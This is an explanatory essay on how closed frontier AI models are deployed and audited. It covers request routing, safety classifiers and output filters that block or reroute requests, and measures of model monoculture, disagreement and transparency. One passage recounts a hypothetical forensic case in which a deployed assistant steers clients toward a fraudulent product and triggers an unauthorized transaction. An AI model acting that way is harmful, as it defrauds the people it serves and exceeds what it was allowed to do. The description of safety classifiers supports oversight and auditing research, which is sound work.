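# Measuring How Closed Frontier AI Models Are Deployed and How Much They Disagree

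## Closed models and what outsiders can see of them

A closed model is an AI model whose developer keeps its parameters private. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it computes from an input. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, inspect it and change it. Everyone else can only send requests to a service that the developer or a licensed host runs, and see the responses. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) classed the most powerful generative models of its time as closed, and more recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are closed too.

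This matters for governance because some proposed AI rules depend on facts about all deployed models together: each model's share of use, and how often two models would answer the same question differently. The company that runs a closed model (its provider) holds most of the records on its use and sets the terms on which others can study its answers.

Models described as "closed" differ in how much access they give users. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list seven degrees of openness in the *International AI Safety Report* and note that people often call the first four closed. Users have no access at all to Google's Flamingo, which is at the most closed degree. Midjourney v7, an image generator, is available only through a specific application. Claude 4 has an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The fourth degree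 adds fine-tuning, in which a customer trains the model further on the customer's own examples. DeepSeek R1, which anyone can download, is an open-weight model rather than a closed one.

### The path of one request

The number of ChatGPT users doesn't show how many people use any one model, because the model that answers can depend on the user's plan, settings and remaining allowance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from October 2026, a paying user who selects GPT-6 gets GPT-6 Sol at most settings and GPT-6 Astra at the "Pro" setting, while a free user gets GPT-5.6 Luna. A user who exhausts an allowance may be switched to another model.

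Developers who use the API name a model in each request, but that name can be an alias for another model. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* lists "gpt-5.6" as an alias for gpt-5.6-sol. Sometimes a third company chooses the model. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) describes a setting in which Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, picks a model for each request based on the request's complexity and which models are available. The candidates include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI. Such a service acts as a gateway, passing requests to more than one provider and handling traffic across them.

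The service places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's words. A business that builds an app on a closed model also writes a system prompt, and may attach documents or the customer's history. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overwhelming majority of closed chat products use a hidden and undocumented system prompt. Claude is one of the few whose provider publishes any part of it.

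Safety filters then examine the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the company's classifiers as smaller automated AI systems that detect when a request falls into a restricted area. They run on every request to a Fable model and cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. If they flag a biology question, a less capable model, Opus 5, may answer in Fable's place; for offensive cybersecurity the substitute is Opus 4.8. Anthropic's apps switch models by default and show the user a notice and a label with the name of the model that answered. Over the API, the customer has to set up switching; otherwise their software receives a stop reason. Requests that try to extract the model's private reasoning are not passed to a substitute.

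The model then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), a separate procedure picks a token, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Many products have the model write hidden reasoning before the answer. Filters can also act on the output. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs misuse classifiers while the text is appearing, and these sometimes pause it for several seconds or block it.

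An outsider who sees an odd answer cannot tell whether the model, the system prompt or a filter produced it. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem and regard it as a serious obstacle to research on language models. It surely is for a linguist, but it is less damaging for a regulator who wants to know what happens to the people using a product, because they receive the combined output of the model, prompt and filters. The regulator still has to specify which combination is being studied, because the same model can be used in many products.

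### Who sees what

The user sees a question, an answer and perhaps a label. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) follows one imaginary incident through three investigations to show what everyone else can see. In this incident, a financial advisory firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorized transaction.

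The firm, as the business customer, has the logs, the system prompt, the documents the assistant consulted and a trace of each action it took. It can replay parts of the episode but cannot inspect the model's internals. The provider can, and it can also check whether anyone poisoned the fine-tuning data. An outside regulator's conclusions are weaker because it has only inputs, outputs, timing and anything else observable from outside. Getting more requires the provider's cooperation, for which Dehghantanha and Homayoun find no standardized procedure.

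Cloud hosts and gateways can also stand between the customer and the provider. Anthropic's models are sold through hosts including Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. A host has to meter traffic to bill for it, so it should know how much each model is used on its own platform. The operator of a gateway such as Copilot's automatic mode knows how users divide between Anthropic and OpenAI, which neither company knows, but only for its own customers.

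Even the provider often doesn't see everything about how its own model is used. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or a safety need requires it. Approved customers can have zero data retention. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company then retains neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, with an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. A newer scheme, which OpenAI was testing with early customers in August 2026, looks for patterns across many requests, but OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert.

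OpenAI classes usage statistics and billing information as system data, separate from customer content. So for a customer with zero retention, the provider can still count the requests but cannot reread the answers. No provider has its competitors' counts, so each knows its own use but, like everyone else, has to guess total use when calculating its share.

### Levels of access

Outsiders can stand in several different relations to a closed model. The table gives one use for each.

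| Level of access | What the outsider gets | One thing it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Published statistics | Figures that the provider or a researcher has released | Judging the overall scale of use |
| Chat product | Answers as an ordinary user receives them | Showing that a product can give a particular harmful answer |
| API, text only | Answers to requests that a program sends in bulk | Putting the same thousand questions to two models and comparing the replies |
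| API with log-probabilities or fine-tuning | Also the model's probabilities for pieces of text, or the ability to train it further | Telling a firm answer from a near coin-toss |
| Parameter-level access | The ability to run, inspect or modify the model using its parameters and internal activations | Investigating whether one model derives from another |
| Internal records | Logs, usage counts, version histories, training documentation | Counting the requests that each model answered last month |

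Published statistics are the easiest of these to obtain and usually the vaguest. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but the figure doesn't show how many use each model.

Most outside testers have text-only access to the models they test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this black-box access and describes it as typical of current third-party evaluations.

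Access to log-probabilities, the level above text alone, has been shrinking. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a possible next piece of text. Two models may both answer "yes" to a question, one with a probability of 99 per cent and the other with 51, but a researcher who sees only the text would have to ask many times to detect the difference. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI cloud service. A year later, a developer asked on Google's forum why the newest models no longer returned them and was told that this was intended for the whole 3.X series (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). In OpenAI's GPT-6 family, log-probabilities work only with the model's reasoning switched off, which is possible in the smaller GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1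 Sol.

OpenAI is also phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. In May 2026 it closed the service to organizations that had never used it, and after January 6, 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new jobs. Researchers who want to study how a model behaves after further training will have to fine-tune a model elsewhere or negotiate access with OpenAI.

Developers can give evaluators access to a model's parameters without handing over a copy. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that evaluators can use a special interface while the parameters stay on the developer's servers, or can visit the developer's premises.

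The last row of the table is separate from the levels of access above it, because an auditor could have every parameter of a model and still not know how many people use it. Charnock and colleagues similarly separate access to a model from information about it. They group the information into training data, deployment configurations, internal evaluations and safety mitigations, and none of these groups includes usage counts. That is reasonable for their purpose, which is testing a model for dangerous capabilities, but an evaluator with the highest level of access in their scheme would still not learn how widely a model is used.

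The usual terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" obscure this further, because writers define "grey-box" differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for an investigator who has deployment logs and prompts but nothing from inside the model. Charnock and colleagues use it for partial access to the inside, such as log-probabilities. Someone promised "grey-box access" could therefore receive either usage records or model probabilities, and someone who needs one may have little use for the other.

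### Use, behaviour and parameters

People discussing access often conflate data about a model's use, access to its behaviour and access to its parameters. An invented example may help distinguish them. In a town where 100 employers use AI models to screen job applications, 60 use model A, 30 use model B and 10 use model C.

Deployment share is the fraction of all use in a defined market that goes to one model or provider, and it depends on the unit used to count use. If 60 per cent of the town's employers use A, then A's share by employers is 60 per cent. But if those employers are mostly small shops that together receive 3,000 of the town's 10,000 applications, A's share by applications is 30 per cent. A would therefore exceed a limit of one half only if share were measured by employers.

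Cross-model disagreement is the rate at which two models give materially different answers to the same inputs. Suppose a researcher sends the same 500 applications to models A and B, and in 40 cases one recommends an interview and the other recommends rejection. The disagreement rate is then 8 per cent. Two rejections worded differently count as agreement.

Suppose the town council rules that no model may screen more than half of all applications, and that the two most widely used models must differ on at least one application in twenty. This is a governance condition, meaning a rule or theoretical requirement that is met or not depending on a measurable property of deployed models. The council is worried about monoculture, where many decisions depend on the same model or on models that behave alike. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's software may then be wrongly rejected by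 every other employer's too. If A and B make mistakes on the same applications more often than they would if their errors were independent, their errors are correlated.

The council cannot check the first half of its rule by putting questions to the models, however many it asks. It needs data about use, from the employers, the providers or a gateway. The second half is mostly a matter of behaviour, and a researcher with two API accounts and a pile of applications can make a start on it without anyone's permission beyond the ordinary terms of service. (Mostly, because somebody still has to establish which two models are the most widely used.)

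Parameters matter, if at all, only when the council asks why A and B agree. Both developers may have trained on much the same text, one model may derive from the other, or the applicants whom both reject may simply be unqualified. A researcher can narrow this down using only the text that goes into and comes out of the models. If both models start rejecting an application when the researcher adds a two-year gap in employment, the gap is part of the reason. Tracing the shared pattern to something inside the models is harder. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that research into a model's internal mechanisms is impossible with a closed model and only sometimes possible with access to the parameters, since it may also require the training data or the code. These are also internal records that the provider holds.

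## How a governance condition would be tested

A rule that no model may make more than half of all hiring decisions is easy to write, and anyone with the right records could check it. Justifying a limit of half is harder. Researchers have described several ways that relying heavily on one model, or on models that behave alike, could do harm, but they don't supply thresholds. The harms also depend on different properties of the deployed models, so a regulator has to decide which harm it is worried about before deciding what to measure.

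### How shared models could do harm

The best-known formal argument is in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either human but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

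Suppose an algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate third. If two firms both use it, they hire the candidates it ranks first and second, and both miss her. If the second firm had used its own evaluator, it would have had a separate chance of spotting her. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that losing this chance can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy. Their theorem assumes that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list. It also assumes that a firm that hires second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, although their hires would be better on average if both had kept their human evaluators.

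The calculated losses from sharing an algorithm are small. In an example with three candidates, the combined value of the two hires falls by about 4 per cent. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and if the algorithm is much better than the humans, every firm should use it. So a regulator who knew only how many firms used the algorithm could not tell whether it was causing this kind of harm. The regulator would also need to know how accurate the algorithm and the human evaluators were, which requires knowing how well the rejected candidates would have done in the job.

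Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, are concerned with the applicants rather than the firms. They say that a person experiences systemic failure when every decision-maker gives that person a bad outcome, and they measure how far this exceeds chance with a ratio:

H = (fraction of people whom every system fails) ÷ (product of the systems' separate failure rates)

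For example, suppose three employers' systems each wrongly reject 20 per cent of good applicants. If their errors were independent, 0.8 per cent of good applicants would be rejected by all three. If 4 per cent actually are, H is 5.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems built from shared components have a higher H. Using credit and census data, they trained models to predict, for example, whether a person had a job or health insurance. They gave all the models the same training examples in some runs and gave each model its own in others. Sharing the examples generally raised H but hardly changed the models' individual error rates, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the increase.

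Sharing a whole model gave mixed results. On a set of face photographs, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on CLIP, a shared image model, which the researchers had not expected. On language tasks, an adaptation method that left 99.92 per cent of the shared parameters unchanged produced about as much homogenization as one that changed them all. These models were small by current standards, but the results suggest that counting the products built on one model is a poor substitute for checking whether they fail the same people.

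Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain why shared data can have this effect. If a model has probability q of being wrong about a particular person, then k models trained on separate data are all wrong about that person with probability qᵏ, which shrinks quickly as k grows. But if the training data contain nobody from a rare group of qualified applicants, every model trained on those data may reject the group's members, and training more models on the same data won't help.

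A failure in one model can also affect all its users at once. Bengio and colleagues warn that when many users rely on a few models, each of those models becomes a single point of failure. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found little research on predicting or mitigating such failures. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified concentration among model and infrastructure providers as a possible threat to the financial system. An individual bank cannot see this shared dependency because it doesn't know which models its competitors use.

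For this harm, the largest market share matters most, but backups also matter. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. If a model has 60 per cent of a market and three quarters of its customers can switch at once, an outage stops 15 per cent of the market rather than 60. This assumes the other providers can together handle 85 per cent of the traffic, more than twice their usual 40 per cent. Backups also do little about a model that keeps running but gives bad answers, since nobody knows to switch.

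The last of these harms, which researchers call knowledge collapse, is slower. AI models increasingly learn from text that other AI models wrote, and over many rounds this can narrow and distort what they know. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested whether having more models helps. Hodel and West divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its portion and then wrote new text, which they pooled, shuffled and redistributed as training data. They repeated this for ten rounds, checking each time how well the models predicted real text.

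A single model trained on all the text did best at first but deteriorated quickly. The group of sixteen started badly, since each model had seen only a sixteenth of the text, and then improved. Averaged over ten rounds, four models did best. Over twenty rounds, the best number was higher still, so the experiment doesn't identify a fixed number of models that a rule should require. The benefit of diversity persisted when a tenth of each round's training data was original text, and it grew when the model size increased from 125 million to 350 million parameters. Frontier models are probably thousands of times larger than the larger of these.

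Hodel and West measure diversity as an effective number of models, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of model i. With equal shares, this equals the number of models. All the groups in the experiment had equal shares, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one of four models writes 90 per cent of the text. The effective number in that case would be about 1.5.

### Three formulas

Concentration is the sum of the squared shares:

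C = Σᵢ pᵢ²

C is the probability that two users picked at random use the same model. Competition authorities call this measure the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to judge how concentrated a market is.

C takes no account of how the models behave. Two near-copies with half the market each give a C of 0.5, as do two models that disagree about everything. Ecologists have the same difficulty with species, and one of their solutions is Rao's quadratic entropy. As Eguchi (2026), in *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity*, explains, it is the expected dissimilarity between two individuals drawn independently from a community. For AI models, the dissimilarity can be dᵢⱼ, the rate at which models i and j disagree:

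Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

The sum runs over ordered pairs, so it counts A with B and also B with A. Q is then the probability that two random users who ask the same question get materially different answers. If different models always disagreed, Q would equal 1 − C.

Disagreement isn't valuable in itself, though, and a regulator may care more about the probability that two users are both served a wrong answer to the same question:

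W = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ eᵢⱼ

Here eᵢⱼ is the probability that models i and j are both wrong. If both users have the same model, and it always answers a question the same way, eᵢᵢ is its error rate.

For questions with only two possible answers, W and Q are closely linked. The two users disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so the expected number of wrong answers between them is 2W + Q. It is also twice the average error rate, weighted by share. Therefore

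W = (average error rate) − Q/2

With two possible answers, more disagreement means fewer shared errors, provided that the average error rate stays the same. But that rate may change. For example, adding a model that tosses a coin would raise Q in most markets, but it would also raise the error rate. With more than two possible answers, more disagreement may not mean fewer shared errors even if the average error rate stays the same, because two models can disagree and both be wrong.

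### An example in which the shares decide

Suppose that three models, A, B and C, serve a market, and that outside researchers have measured how often they disagree: A and B on 30 per cent of questions, A and C on 35 per cent, B and C on 25 per cent. An invented law requires Q to be at least 0.185. If the shares of A, B and C are 60, 25 and 15 per cent, then

Q = 2 × (0.60 × 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.15 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.15 × 0.25) ≈ 0.172

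and the market fails. If the shares are 40, 35 and 25 per cent, Q is about 0.198 and the market passes. Concentration is 0.445 in the first case and 0.345 in the second.

The models behave identically in the two cases. Researchers who knew only that A's share was between 40 and 60 per cent could not tell whether the market complied with the law, even if they had measured every disagreement rate perfectly.

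With these disagreement rates, no division of users among the three models can raise Q above about 0.202, so meeting a legal minimum of 0.21 would require changing the models. Eguchi proposes a similar comparison for ecology, between a community's diversity and the maximum that local conditions allow.

A market that fails the condition may be only slightly more exposed to shared errors than one that passes. Suppose each question has two possible answers and each model is wrong on 20 per cent of the questions. Then W is 11.4 per cent in the market that fails and 10.1 per cent in the one that passes, compared with 20 per cent if everyone used a single model. Both markets have most of the protection against shared errors, so a legislator would need a reason for drawing the line between them.

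There is a further complication, which ecologists can ignore. Eguchi's definition sets the dissimilarity between a species and itself at zero, but a language model picks its words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. Suppose each of the three models contradicts itself 10 per cent of the time. The law could treat this in at least three ways:

| Treatment of self-disagreement | Q with shares 60/25/15 | Q with shares 40/35/25 |
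|---|---|---|
| Ignore it, setting dᵢᵢ to zero | 0.172 (fails) | 0.198 (passes) |
| Count it, setting dᵢᵢ to 0.10 | 0.216 (passes) | 0.232 (passes) |
| Subtract 0.10 from each disagreement rate between models | 0.116 (fails) | 0.132 (fails) |

Counting self-disagreement makes sense for describing what users receive, since two customers of the same model may well get different answers. Subtracting it makes sense for finding out whether the models really differ, because otherwise a company could sell one model under two names and claim that the two disagreed on a tenth of questions. Legislators have to specify the method in the rule, because that choice matters more here than the shares do.

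### Whether these are the right conditions

All of this assumes that monoculture is bad. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that its critics have overstated the case. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on hiring.)

Hedden and Raghavan start with the fear that a person whom one algorithm rejects will be rejected everywhere. If 90 firms have one job each and 100 people apply, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. With a single algorithm, the first firm hires the top-ranked applicant, the second hires the next, and so on, so a person rejected by one firm can still be hired by another. A shared algorithm may change who is left out, and it could leave out a whole social group if it is badly biased. But separate algorithms can also combine to exclude a group, even when none of them ranks its members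 at the bottom, and Hedden and Raghavan find no general reason to expect one arrangement to be worse.

I find this persuasive for hiring, lending and university admissions, where the number of places is roughly fixed.

The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that gives medical or legal advice. There is no fixed supply of correct answers, so when a shared model misleads one user, nobody else gets a better answer. Hedden and Raghavan limit the argument to settings that resemble hiring and leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

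They take the loss of information more seriously. A system that always recommends whoever currently looks best may never discover that it has underrated someone. In their simulations of repeated hiring, firms with independent information identified the best candidates more reliably than firms that shared a single, equally good source. But a single algorithm that pooled all the firms' information identified them about as reliably, and its hires were better overall.

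This is awkward for rules based on C or Q. If everyone uses one pooled algorithm, the market has the highest possible concentration and, if the algorithm is consistent, a Q of zero. In the example above, a majority vote of A, B and C would be wrong on 10 to 15 per cent of questions, depending on how often all three err together, whereas each model alone is wrong on 20 per cent. The average user would be better off, yet the market would break the law. W would also be 10 to 15 per cent, so two users would be about as likely as before, or somewhat more likely, to be wrong together. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that pooling may be impractical, since someone has to collect the information and pay for it.

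Other critics accept that monoculture can reduce welfare and ask by how much. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extend the 2021 hiring model, which Jon Kleinberg co-developed, to any number of firms and sources of advice. They compare the best total value the firms could achieve with the total at equilibrium, when no firm can gain by changing its own source of advice. The ratio of the first to the second, called the price of anarchy, is at most 2.

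The proof divides the people the firms would hire under the best arrangement into two groups: those an earlier firm takes at equilibrium, and those still available when their firm's turn comes. If the first group accounts for at least half the total value, the equilibrium already captures that half. If not, suppose each firm alone switched to the advice it would use under the best arrangement. The amounts the firms could expect from these separate switches add up to at least half the total. No firm gains by switching at equilibrium, so together the firms must already be getting at least that much.

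The answer, which Kleinberg and colleagues call reassuring, rules out unlimited losses. But a ratio of 2 means losing half the possible value, and they construct a case that comes arbitrarily close to it. The bound also holds only if, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put the better one ahead as behind, wherever it places everyone else. If rankings can violate this condition without limit, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. If the correct order is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the bound is 1 + 1/(1 − δ)². A bias that makes the correct order half as likely as the wrong one therefore raises the bound from 2 to 5.

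### What a measurement could settle

Researchers could check some of the facts in this dispute. They could give a screening model pairs of applicants of known ability and count how often it ranks the weaker one higher, which would help show whether the reassuring bound applies. They could also follow the same applicants across many employers before and after those employers adopt a common system, and count how many end up with no job. Hedden and Raghavan call for natural experiments of this sort. Bommasani and colleagues note that measuring H requires only black-box access to the systems, but that privacy constraints may make it difficult or impossible to link one person's results across employers.

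It is harder to establish whether models agree too much, because the answer depends on how much agreement to expect from independent models. Suppose that half the questions in a test are easy and two models always get them right, while on the hard half each model is right half the time, independently of the other. Each is wrong on 25 per cent of all questions, so multiplying their error rates gives an expected 6.25 per cent of questions that both get wrong. The actual figure is 12.5 per cent, so H is 2, even though the models' errors overlap more than expected only because both find the same questions hard.

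Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that allowing for difficulty in this way can shrink or even reverse estimates of excess agreement. They also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain any pattern of agreement. The estimates also depend on which models are compared. When they analysed only classifiers of one type, their method attributed the shared mistakes to difficult questions, and the similarity appeared only after they added other types. A rule against "excessive" correlation would therefore have to specify both the baseline and the models to compare. W needs no baseline, because it is the rate at which two users are both misled, whatever the cause.

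Other disagreements are about what counts as harm. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher and co-author of *Picking on the Same Person*, holds that applicants whom software screens out before any human sees them have been denied a chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance to win the championship when the season began, and that being considered by a human usually does little for someone who isn't hired. Creel's view implies that a regulator should count the applicants whom every system screens out, which it could do from the systems' outputs, while Hedden and Raghavan's implies that it should count who ends up with a job, which would require the employers' records.

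## The case for giving outsiders usage data and deeper access

Employers hold some of these missing records, but AI companies hold most. Researchers who want more openness demand that those companies publish figures on how people use their models and give outside evaluators more than a text interface. The case for usage figures is stronger for the governance conditions discussed above, because testing cannot reveal a model's share of use.

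### What the Transparency Index asks for

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed inventory of what AI companies withhold. Foundation models are general-purpose models that many different products run on. Wan, Klyman and their colleagues, who include Rishi Bommasani, first author of *Picking on the Same Person*, call transparency about AI companies' practices "an essential public good", necessary for governing the companies, reducing harm to society and promoting competition.

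The Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 about the resources that go into a model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use and consequences. The team scored 13 companies on their flagship models of May 2025, all from earlier generations than today's. Seven companies filled in their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team compiled reports from public documents. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

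The average company earned only 25 per cent of the points for usage data, even though the indicators require little detail. To earn the point for amount of usage, a company must give the number of queries per month through each of its five largest distribution channels, such as its own API or a cloud host. A figure as rough as "50 million" is enough. For geography, even an incomplete breakdown by country is acceptable.

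The table shows what five of the companies disclosed about use and access.

| Disclosed? | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | Meta (Llama 4) | xAI (Grok 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels for which it has usage data | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Amount of usage | No | No | No | No | No |
| Usage by type of task | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usage by country | No | Yes | No | No | No |
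| Data retention and deletion policy | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Products, customers and benefits (points out of 7) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| How researchers can get API credits | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of outsiders with special access | No | No | No | No | No |
| Open weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Supported agent protocols | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Total score out of 100 | 35 | 46 | 41 | 31 | 14 |

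(Agent protocols are standards for how AI agents exchange messages with other software.)

The seven points for products, customers and benefits cover much of what a regulator would want to know about a market. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave OpenAI one of the seven, for naming its own products that ran on o3. OpenAI gave no figures for those products' monthly users or for the split between consumers and businesses, and it didn't name its largest business customers or government contracts.

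Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic withheld the same four items. The company had published case studies of more than 50 business customers but didn't show which were the largest. It earned its two points for naming its own products and for a case study that measured learning gains among African schoolchildren. It also named the four channels through which it distributed Claude 4, while OpenAI didn't list its main channels for o3.

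### What the scores can and cannot support

The model-access scores measure what companies disclose about access, not how much access they give. OpenAI scored zero out of four, even though it ran a public program offering researchers up to $1,000 in API credits. The program didn't earn a point because OpenAI hadn't published its selection criteria or a deadline for decisions. A company that announced it gave researchers no credits would have earned that point. OpenAI had also named several organizations that tested o3 before release, including the American and British government AI institutes, but this didn't earn a point because Stanford CRFM wanted statistics covering everyone with special access.

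The usage scores also need careful reading. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, earned all five points for usage data, yet Wan and colleagues write that no company provides detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. The likely explanation is that the team sometimes awards a point when a company says it lacks the information because someone else holds it. IBM and Writer both disclosed that they lack usage information from the businesses that deploy their models, which is useful to know but doesn't help in calculating market share.

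Suppose instead that three providers did publish their monthly query counts, rounded to one significant figure: 50 million for model A, 20 million for B and 10 million for C. A's true count could be between 45 and 55 million, B's between 15 and 25 million and C's between 9.5 and 15 million, so A's share would be between 53 and 69 per cent. A regulator could tell that A had more than half the market but not whether it had more than 60 per cent. The Index also covers only flagship models, and a company's cheaper models may well handle more traffic. To enforce a share limit, a regulator would need exact counts for every model, considerably more than the Index requires.

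Wan and colleagues argue that companies are secretive largely by choice. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, so the industry's circumstances neither force companies to disclose nor prevent it. This is a good argument about training data, where IBM earned every point and several rivals earned none. It is weaker for usage, because IBM and Writer are in a different business from some of their rivals. Wan and colleagues point out that both sell to businesses that want assurances before they buy, and neither runs a mass-market chatbot.

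Anthropic is a better example, because it competes directly with OpenAI and has still published a good deal. It released findings from a million consumer conversations and listed the 30 countries with the largest shares of Claude's use. But these are fractions of an undisclosed total. If a country accounts for 5 per cent of Claude's use and 2 per cent of ChatGPT's, ChatGPT may still be far more popular there. Combining breakdowns from several providers requires each provider's total usage, which none of the five companies in the table disclosed.

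### Why the average score fell

The average transparency score in the Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, mostly because the team scored a different set of companies. The four new companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The nine companies scored in both years averaged 49 in 2025, down only five or six points from 2024.

That smaller fall combines large losses and large gains. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16. Part of Mistral's loss reflects its switch from an open-weight flagship model in 2024 to a closed one in 2025. Mistral also stopped preparing its own report, which matters because a company can use its report to disclose information that isn't in public documents.

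The indicators changed too. Of the 100 in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from older ones and only nine were the same. The team deliberately made some harder. In 2024 a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Wan and colleagues don't estimate how much of the fall the harder indicators caused.

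Some companies did disclose less, regardless of the scoring. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it named no provider. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74 per cent to 30 per cent in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

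None of this shows that companies are publishing less about *use*. The team carried over only two of the twelve indicators on usage data and impact from earlier editions, one on geography and one on companies' own products, so the other ten have no earlier scores for comparison. The December 2025 edition also appears to be the latest, since Wan and colleagues' 2026 journal paper is the same edition.

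### More about use, little about harm

Another review, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), concluded that the public has more information than ever about AI usage and its possible effects on the labour market. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups. Its report examined 13 organizations and more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It rated the leading organizations' progress on sharing usage information as significant, but rated the rest of the field's progress as limited in one summary table and moderate in the other.

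The same review found that nobody outside the companies knows how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown. Some companies volunteer information about security incidents, but broader harms to users often go unreported.

Usage information has grown a lot without revealing more about harm. A table showing that a tenth of conversations concern health, for example, doesn't show how many of the answers were wrong or whether anyone acted on them. Somebody has to check a sample of the answers and, ideally, find out what happened afterwards to learn this.

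Incident reports don't fill the gap on their own either, because outsiders need usage totals to interpret incident counts, as well as to measure concentration. Suppose model A causes 200 confirmed incidents in a year while answering 10 billion requests, and model B causes 50 while answering 1 billion. A causes more incidents in total, but B has the higher rate, with 50 incidents per billion requests compared with 20 for A.

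In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six universities. They found that corporate research increasingly focused on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, while attention to problems in deployed systems, such as bias, had declined. They recommend giving outside researchers more access to deployment data.

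A count of papers can't show that missing data caused the gap. The companies have the data, yet their own researchers were the ones turning away from studying deployment. Their priorities, or a reluctance to publish awkward findings, seem more likely causes. That arguably strengthens the case for outside access, because it suggests that the people best placed to study deployed models won't do it unprompted, or won't publish what they find.

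Partnership on AI also observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly concern disclosure "behind closed doors", and it thinks private disclosure alone cannot create public trust.

Private disclosure may well be enough to enforce a rule. If every provider sent a regulator its monthly request counts in confidence, the regulator could calculate each provider's share and announce whether anyone had exceeded the limit. Publication matters more when people are deciding what the limit should be. The hiring research shows that this is a hard problem on which researchers disagree, and a regulator working alone with secret figures is unlikely to solve it. Outsiders also couldn't catch the regulator's mistakes without seeing the figures. Letting selected researchers study the data under supervision, as Anthropic did in a 2026 pilot, is a compromise between private disclosure and publication.

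### What testing from outside misses

Scientists want deeper access to the models themselves so they can explain how models behave, and auditors want it so they can find out whether a model is safe.

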